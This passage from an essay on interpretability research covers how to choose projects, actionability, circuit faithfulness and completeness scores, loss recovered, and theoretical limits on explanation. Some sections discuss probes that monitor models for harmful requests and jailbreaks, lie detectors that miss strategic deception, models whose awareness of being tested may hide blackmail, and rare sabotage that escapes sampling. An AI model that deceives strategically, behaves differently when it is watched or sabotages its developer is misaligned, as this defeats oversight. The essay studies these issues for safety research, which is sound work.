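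The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and moved most of its effort elsewhere, while keeping them for discovery. The evidence supports this fairly narrow conclusion. All of these tasks began with a concept the researcher had already chosen, and the probing tasks supplied labelled examples, which suits a method that learns directly from labels. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies, so the two are not fully independent. There are also exceptions, such as a study the team mentions in which sparse autoencoders did better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

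Later work raised a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find a model's true features. Nobody has a list of these for a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete inventory of a model's concepts, but it matters less to someone looking for leads, who may need only one good feature.

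### Explanations that lead to decisions

Google DeepMind applies its test mainly when choosing a project. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for judging finished work. Under this standard, interpretability work is *actionable* if its insights about an AI model inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight, such as a developer removing bad training data or a doctor overriding a diagnosis.

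Actionability has two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from a vague remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full instructions. *Validation* is how strong the evidence is that the action helps. Research can start low on both and still lead to something useful. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study that described certain layers of a network as a kind of memory. It recommended no action, but other researchers later built on it to develop tested methods for editing the facts a model has learned.

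Their checklist has six steps:

1. Define a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who would use the findings.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the actions, where possible, and measure the effects.
5. Test them in realistic settings, with large models and natural data.
6. Judge the results by whether they beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, hold up in other settings, leave unrelated abilities intact and make sense to the intended users.

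Even researchers who aim to be useful often fall short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on incentives, because journals and conferences accept new methods without any demonstration of their use and may dismiss applications as mere engineering.

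Their standard is broader than Google DeepMind's because they count improvements in performance as well as safety. Some safety researchers see the performance improvements as a drawback, since the same insight could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

### Scoring one study

The harmful-request study scores high on concreteness. Smith and colleagues suggest linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. They specify the model (Gemma 2 9B), the layer that worked best (layer 20) and how to combine the scores from different parts of a prompt, so a developer could build the monitor from their description.

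Its validation is good but incomplete. Near-perfect results on unfamiliar jailbreaks are strong evidence, but the researchers tested the probe on collections of prompts rather than traffic from a working service, where harmful requests may be rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe that catches every one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for each real case. The researchers also mainly compared two kinds of probe, whereas the checklist calls for testing whether the method beats something simpler, such as asking a language model to classify the request.

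The decision to cut back on sparse autoencoders doesn't count towards the score, because it was a decision about interpretability research. This is an odd consequence of the definition, since the result may have saved many researchers months of work.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition would score low on both dimensions despite its good causal evidence, because validation measures whether an action helps, not whether the explanation is true. Conversely, Smith and colleagues have a probe that works, but they don't know whether the model represents harmful intent as a single concept or the probe is combining many others. Someone who wants to block harmful requests may not need to know, but the probe alone explains little about how the model recognises them.

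### Discoveries that nobody could have justified

A commenter whom others in the thread call Richard told Google DeepMind that this way of thinking steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. In his view, practical safety work reduces risk only with some luck and can easily do harm. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

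Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of the AI systems people now worry about. Richard replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field set this aside for results that were easier to measure. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

Newton and Darwin show that demanding a theory of change could block great work, but not that researchers without one do better on average, because the examples leave out the curious people who found nothing. Induction heads are a closer comparison. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits their discovery with leading to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer. Orgad and colleagues say that it directly influenced one of these, Mamba. Researchers described induction heads in 2021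 and 2022, so the benefit arrived well within ten years, but it is hard to see how anyone could have promised it in advance. The benefit was also a gain in performance, which would not have counted towards Google DeepMind's aim.

David Bau, in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), defends curiosity with the example of Galileo. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had a useful and lucrative trade making lenses for spectacles. After a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass, Galileo built a better one and showed Venice's senators ships far out at sea. They saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

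Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people now have a second example of intelligence to study, one they can take apart. He accepts that practical work such as detecting deception is urgent. But he also wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no use.

A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long thought about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and added this to his essay. With that change, the story fits Google DeepMind's exploratory route quite well. Galileo had a new instrument, an almost unexplored setting and a major question that his observations could help answer. But he had no practical goal, which is what the team insists on most for researchers who share its aims.

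The team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and that some researchers should do it. But it believes too many already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. The team doesn't support this with a count of researchers, and admits that it can't easily tell whether complete reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. It treats the two-week limit as a time to check progress, after which researchers can continue or try another approach to the same problem.

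### The case for understanding everything

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the team's abandoned goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and together they can mislead. With a proper debugger, programmers often discover several wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed making.

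His other reason is that AGI will probably differ a lot from current models. If people know only that a safety method works now, they may get no warning before it stops working. Knowing why it works gives them a better chance of predicting when it will stop.

Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can measure how simple their circuits are and how well those circuits account for a model's behaviour. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is progress, but it comes from new models that they trained to be easier to interpret. Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models, but he and his colleagues have not yet shown that they do.

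One critic in the comments questioned whether full understanding is possible. The critic argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that being certain about even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The critic saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give better answers than other methods do, but still liked most of the projects and wanted them to continue.

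Google DeepMind lists several practical obstacles. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders still leave significant errors. Models' behaviour is also more complicated now that they work through long conversations and use tools. The team can't rule out success, but wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks. Gao would accept measures specific to interpretability as signs of progress. Sparse autoencoders give a reason for caution about such measures, since better reconstructions did not lead to clearly better probes. But Gao has stricter measures in mind, and every existing method scores zero on the strictest of them.

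### When the score takes over

Practical measures can mislead too. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception. The team recommends continuing to look for ways in which the proxy could differ from the ultimate goal, testing the method on different data, and changing the task if necessary. This helps when researchers can imagine the difference, but is less reliable when the goal concerns future systems, because they can't yet compare success on the proxy with success on the goal itself.

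The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises another problem, one that would remain even if the proxy tracked its goal perfectly. The blogger describes two ways to judge research: by how much it helps people understand a model, and by how much it improves a chosen result. Interpretability methods take extra work because they use a model's internals, but they have to compete with simpler methods that don't. If researchers keep only the methods that win, they will stop doing research that loses the comparison but teaches them something about the model. The blogger thinks researchers should commit either to understanding or to the result.

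The blogger gives the example of the natural language autoencoder, arguing that it fails as an explanation because researchers can't trace a description to a particular part of the model's activity, and that it may fail as a safety tool because it can invent details. The first criticism is fair, but the second underrates the autoencoder as a source of leads. Anthropic followed one such lead to faulty training examples for Claude Opus 4.6.

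Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. The auditing game does this, because players gain nothing by improving the model's performance. This weakens the claim that researchers have to choose a side. But such tasks work only for questions with a known answer or a testable prediction, so the danger remains for early research that has neither.

### Leaving the objective task until last

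Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic does practical research with less planning. According to Google DeepMind, the team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes and steering until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not much help along the way.

One project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant", the character a chat model plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent the Assistant. They could then ask objective questions, such as whether holding the model at a high value in this direction would make it harder to jailbreak without reducing its abilities. A strict two-week limit could have ended the project before they had anything to test.

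An objective task can also do harm if researchers aim for it too early. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone. A team that kept adjusting the vectors until the model misbehaved could have caused the misbehaviour it was trying to measure. Researchers could reasonably optimise the vectors to suppress evaluation awareness, but they had to measure the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it.

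Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team is unusually successful and its freedom is justified. The team is often among the first to look inside a new model, so it has a good chance of finding something, and its members are good at judging which leads to follow. Google DeepMind doubts that most researchers have these advantages.

### Facts, time and aims

Several of these disagreements are about facts, namely whether better methods will overcome networks' tendency to compensate for disabled parts, whether higher scores on Gao's measures lead to more useful tools, and whether projects with early feedback make more progress for the same effort. Someone could investigate the last question by following many projects, including the failures. So far, both sides have relied mainly on selected examples, such as a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders or the discoveries of Newton and Galileo.

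Others depend on how much time is left. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. To see how much this matters, let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year, and assume that safety research is useful only if it finishes first. A project that takes *T* years then finishes in time with probability

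(1 − *h*)^T

If *h* is 20%, a one-year project has an 80% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has about 11%. Other things being equal, the longer project would have to be more than seven times as valuable to be the better choice. If *h* is 5%, the chances are 95% and 60%, and the longer project would need to be only about 1.6 times as valuable. Two people could therefore agree about what Gao's research might achieve and still rank it differently because they assume different values of *h*. One of its supporters in the comments argued that "promising" should mean that it could lead somewhere in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That help could make *T* smaller.

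The dispute is only partly about timelines. The team says it would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research progresses faster that way. Richard's objection doesn't depend on having decades to spare either, since he doubts that most practical safety work reliably helps.

Bau disagrees about the aim. He wants to know what thinking is, and no experiment or forecast can show that this isn't worth knowing. Google DeepMind accepts that people who want scientific understanding for its own sake need a North Star less, but still thinks they should test their ideas on objective tasks.

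## How much an explanation must cover

After researchers choose a capability or behaviour to explain, they still have to decide when they have explained it. Sharkey and colleagues treat checking the explanation as the last step in reverse-engineering a network, after breaking the network into parts and describing what each part does. Nobody has accounted for everything a large network does, so the standard for this check has to be lower than a complete explanation. Researchers have proposed several standards, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

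### Three tests for a circuit

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

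Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer a final group of heads, the "name movers", away from "John", so that they copy the remaining name to the output.

The researchers measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. They then switched off the heads outside the circuit by replacing each one's activity with its average on sentences that name three unrelated people. Averaging keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name.

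Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the full model and F(C) the average for the circuit alone. The researchers set three criteria.

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs like the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If someone removes any set of heads *K* from both, the two should still perform alike, so |F(C without *K*) − F(M without *K*)| is small.
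- *Minimality*: the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. For every part, there is some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter.

The gap between the circuit and the model was 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is harder to satisfy. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough for the task. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model breaks only the circuit. Similarly, when the researchers knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over the copying.

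A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them. The circuit and the model stayed close with random subsets and with whole groups such as the name movers. But the circuit failed the hardest test, a search for the worst cases, which found subsets that left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit did better on minimality, since every part changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value under the right conditions.

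A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. It left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer, yet its gap from the full model was only 0.1. It would have ranked above the other circuit on faithfulness, even though removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary's good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence that repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

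The circuit explains only part of how the model does the task. The researchers did not try to explain the MLPs, the layers that process each position in the text separately, although the model can't do the task with only the first one. Their measure also compares only the right name with the wrong one. The right name beat the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the task. A model can prefer "Mary" to "John" but prefer a third word to both, which would explain the difference. An account of how the model chooses between two names doesn't cover those failures.

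### How the test changes the score

The 87% depends heavily on how the researchers switched off the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by switching off whole heads. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) switched off individual connections instead, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

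Other choices lowered the score, such as switching components off at every position in the sentence, or replacing their activity with values from a single other sentence instead of an average. Some results fell below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The original researchers averaged the logit differences and then took a percentage, but taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure.

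An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has the same logit difference on two prompts. If a circuit recovers 0% of it on one and 174% on the other, the average is 87%. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case too.

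Methods for replacing a head's activity test different things, so researchers don't need to agree on one correct method. Replacing the activity with an average preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Setting the activity to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever determines that a name should come next.

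Miller and colleagues demonstrated the problem on tiny transformers whose algorithms they knew, because a compiler had written the weights. One transformer calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Replacing that information with the equivalent from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the calculation, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the second test. Earlier researchers had used the circuit from the second test to judge automatic methods that relied on the first, and had concluded that the methods performed poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of test throughout, all three methods found the correct circuit.

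Other circuits have similarly erratic scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's and another whose logit difference was only 0.07 times. When the researchers included more features, the score moved towards 1, but slowly, and it sometimes moved away again.

A circuit may also fit only the sentences researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one of the small, automatically found circuits tested for the GPT-2 task scored 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it, −0.41 on sentences with filler, and −0.62 on sentences with a third person. Since 0.07 is already a poor score, the result is mainly a warning about automatic methods that keep only a few connections. It doesn't show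 how the hand-built circuit would perform.

All these scores are limited because they compare only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. In the example of the two networks that draw the same skull, a description of the orderly network predicts every pixel that the disorderly one draws, so it is behaviourally faithful to both, but it misdescribes how the disorderly one works. Behavioural faithfulness may be enough for researchers who want to know what a model will do on familiar inputs, but those who want to edit the model, or predict what happens when it breaks, need explanatory faithfulness.

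### What 95% can leave out

A circuit covers one task, whereas a sparse autoencoder should describe a model's activity on any text. To see how much it captures, researchers often measure *loss recovered*. They run the model unchanged, then with the autoencoder's reconstruction patched in place of the activity at one point in the network, and then with that activity ablated (removed). The score is

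(ablated loss − patched loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If the ablated loss is 10, the patched loss 3.35 and the original loss 3, this is 6.65/7, or 95%.

That score looks nearly complete partly because it is measured against an ablated model that performs very badly. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so the ablated model, with a loss of 10, is only slightly better than chance. If removing the activity had raised the loss only to 5, the same reconstruction would have scored 82.5%.

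Suppose loss is proportional to model size raised to the power of −0.083, the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia models. The patched model's loss of 3.35, up from 3, is then what researchers would expect from a model about a quarter of the size. Developers spend a great deal of money to make models four times larger, so the missing 5% may include much of what they paid for.

The score is also an average over all the text. If an ability matters for 1% of tokens, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens from 3 to 10, the average loss rises by only 0.07. A reconstruction that destroyed this ability and preserved everything else would score 99%, and one that scored 95% could have destroyed five such abilities.

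The score is an average, so it doesn't show which abilities are missing. In Smith and colleagues' study of harmful requests, for example, the reconstruction apparently lost information that a probe needed. Researchers who care about a particular ability therefore need to test it separately. The scores for natural language autoencoders are also averages and have the same weakness.

### Once in 100,000 outputs

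An explanation can miss a behaviour completely and still cover almost everything a model does. If the behaviour appears in one of every 100,000 replies, the explanation can still cover the other 99.999%. A model that produces 10 million replies a day would then produce about 100 unexplained ones. Hardly anyone will mind if these contain spelling mistakes, but if they sabotage someone's work, they matter more than all the other replies.

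Testing on random outputs is unlikely to reveal the gap. The behaviour has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a sample of 10,000 outputs. A researcher would need about 300,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even that estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

Researchers could give harmful outputs more weight. If one act of sabotage counted as much as 100,000 ordinary replies, the explanation's coverage would fall from 99.999% to about 50%. But someone would have to choose the weight, which brings back the problem of ranking behaviours by harm, and a weight can't help with an output that nobody has seen. Researchers could instead look for the worst cases deliberately, as Wang and colleagues did when they searched for the sets of heads that would most expose their circuit's flaws. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor similarly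 started with the most suspicious transcripts.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Each of Anthropic's attribution graphs covers one prompt, so the graphs avoid averages. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement of how often they learned something, and it doesn't measure how much of the computation they explained. They also chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of what the model does.

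*Error nodes* in each graph are a more direct sign of what is missing. The readable substitute behind the graph only approximates the original model's activity, so the researchers add an error node for each place where the two differ. An error node can influence later steps and the final answer, but researchers can't say what it represents, and the graph doesn't show what caused it.

With the error nodes included, the graph matches the model's output on that prompt exactly. The match is therefore no evidence that the readable features produced that output, because the error nodes could have. For example, a graph for a sum might show features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" while much of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, which might include the decisive step. Even if interventions on the original model confirm what the features do, the error nodes may contain a second mechanism,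 like GPT-2's backup heads.

Including error nodes is still better than leaving the gap out of the diagram. Without them, the diagram would look just as convincing, but readers couldn't tell how much of the answer it left unexplained.

### Charging an explanation for its length

A copy of the whole network would score perfectly on faithfulness, completeness and loss recovered, yet it would explain nothing. Minimality is one way to exclude it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, described another in 2024. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by adding the surprise contained in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once someone accepts it, both in bits. A lower total is better.

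Suppose a model answers 16 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, each correct answer carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as correctly calling a coin toss, so there are 16 bits to explain.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| A list of all 16 answers | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| A rule that predicts all 16 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A rule that predicts 15 and gets one wrong | 5 | about 5.4 | about 10.4 |

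The last row assumes that people trust the rule to be right 15 times in 16. The list of answers is perfectly accurate but saves no bits. The imperfect rule saves a third of them, so it counts as a partial explanation on this measure.

A short explanation can also reveal more than the evidence used to find it. ARC gives the example of a small logic circuit that outputs "true" on all 256 of its possible inputs. The best explanation takes 23 bits. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs "true" at least 99% of the time would probably arrive at the same explanation, and could then use it to work out that there are no exceptions. If this worked for neural networks, it would help with behaviours too rare to find by sampling. Researchers would explain why a model almost never does something dangerous, then use the explanation to calculate how often it does.

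The bit counts depend partly on notation, since a rule that takes 5 bits in one notation may take 12 in another. A bigger obstacle is that researchers so far have such explanations only for the smallest networks. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as test cases for fully understanding networks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small.

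That gap partly reflects a much stricter standard. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the current goal of this work as predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. A circuit that accounts for 87% of an average falls far short of that standard. ARC argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. If models with a few hundred parameters remain difficult, full understanding of a commercial model seems unlikely to be close. But computers might be able to apply a method developed on small networks to large ones without people reading every step.

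### Short or completely faithful

Two papers from 2026 argue that some of this difficulty is permanent. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, claim to prove that four things can't all be true of an AI system: it works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can understand the explanation of it, and the explanation is completely faithful. Complete faithfulness here means that anyone could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every output to any precision. People can't absorb an explanation that is too long, so the proof only has to show that a completely faithful explanation of a system that performs well in a complex environment can't be short.

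Leaving out small terms, their main inequality is

−log Q(*y*|*x*) + *E* ≥ C(*y*|*x*)

Here *x* is a question and *y* is the right answer. Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the AI gives the right answer, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. *E* is the length of the explanation in bits. C(*y*|*x*), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question.

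A completely faithful explanation lets someone calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to encode the right answer in about −log Q(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation and the code together make a program that produces the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. If the shortest program takes 10,000 bits and encoding the answer with the AI's probabilities takes 1,000, the explanation needs at least about 9,000 bits.

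For chatbots, this inequality is weaker than it sounds. A program can always just print the answer, so C(*y*|*x*) is never much longer than the answer. A one-page reply therefore never requires an explanation much longer than a page, which people could easily read. We also learn little from the inequality when the AI is about as uncertain as the length of the shortest program would suggest, because the first term then accounts for nearly all the complexity. Suzuki and Wang answer that this is not generally the case, but they see little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment.

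The same reasoning makes a better case when applied to many answers at once. Suppose a model reliably knows a million unrelated facts, each of which takes 20 bits to specify. An explanation that lets someone calculate all of the model's answers must contain about 20 million bits, which is several long novels' worth of plain text. So the conclusion is probably right for large language models, although much of the explanation's length would come from facts the model has memorised. Someone could understand how a model stores and retrieves facts without knowing all of them.

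The result rules out only complete faithfulness. It doesn't limit how good a short, partial explanation can be, a question Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. They advise explaining the parts that matter for each application and designing rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. They also note that people who accept a simpler system with worse performance may be able to explain it completely.

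### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that the valuable capabilities of large language models are exactly the ones that readable rules leave out. Cheng takes a full explanation of a model to be a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that followed if-then rules drawn from interviews with human experts. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so the rules can't describe everything a language model does.

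History shows that the expert systems people built were weak, but the argument depends on every possible set of rules being weak. People wrote the rules in those systems from what experts could tell them. Rules extracted from a trained network might contain far more, and if they correctly described the network's behaviour on every input, they would be just as capable as the network. Whether people could read such a large set of rules is a separate question, closer to the one Suzuki and Wang address.

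Cheng's second argument, which doesn't rely on history, is that no number of separate rules can capture a skill whose variables all depend continuously on one another. The example is a cook in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, who carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used before. But formulas can describe variables that depend on each other. Newton used one short formula to describe how planets continuously pull on one another, and the helix that represents numbers in GPT-J is a small example from inside a language model. Some skills may have no short description, but continuous dependence alone doesn't show that.

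Even a sound proof that some capabilities resist explanation would not show that the valuable ones do. Induction heads, for example, are useful, and researchers can explain how they work. Cheng could reply that this explanation is only partial, but Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations are valuable for science and safety, and objects only to pursuing a complete one. Cheng's claim is therefore much less discouraging than the paper's title makes it sound.

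### Narrow questions

The usual reply to both arguments is that hardly anyone needs to explain everything, because a narrow question needs only a narrow explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people only ever interpret a neural network at some scale of precision, and add that the right precision depends on the goal. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more exact one. By this standard, the GPT-2 circuit is good enough to show that the model relies on detecting a repeated name, but not to predict its answer to every prompt.

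*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a sufficient answer can look like. A clinic decides which patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day. It gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin, and half a point for being over 65, and it subtracts 1 if there is another clear cause. Two points are enough for a referral. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5, so the nurse knows that a raised troponin result would change the decision. After the clinic switches to a chatbot, a doctor asks what would change its recommendation, and the chatbot replies only that it depends on the overall picture.

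The doctor needs only a reliable account of how this recommendation depends on the troponin result, not of how the chatbot works in general. The clinic could check that account by changing the troponin entry many times. Pafla and colleagues doubt that looking inside a model will provide such an account, since researchers may mistake their own simplifications for the model's concepts. That is a risk, but an account that correctly predicts the effect of each change is useful to the doctor even if its labels are imperfect.

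The reply works less well for questions that are narrow in subject but cover every possible input. The answer to "Will the model ever sabotage its developer?" depends on everything the model might do in situations that nobody has tested. An explanation that covers 99.999% of outputs could still give the wrong answer. ARC's research addresses such questions, but so far it works only for very small networks. For larger ones, Cheng recommends limiting what a model can reach, for example through permissions, because this doesn't require knowing what happens inside it.
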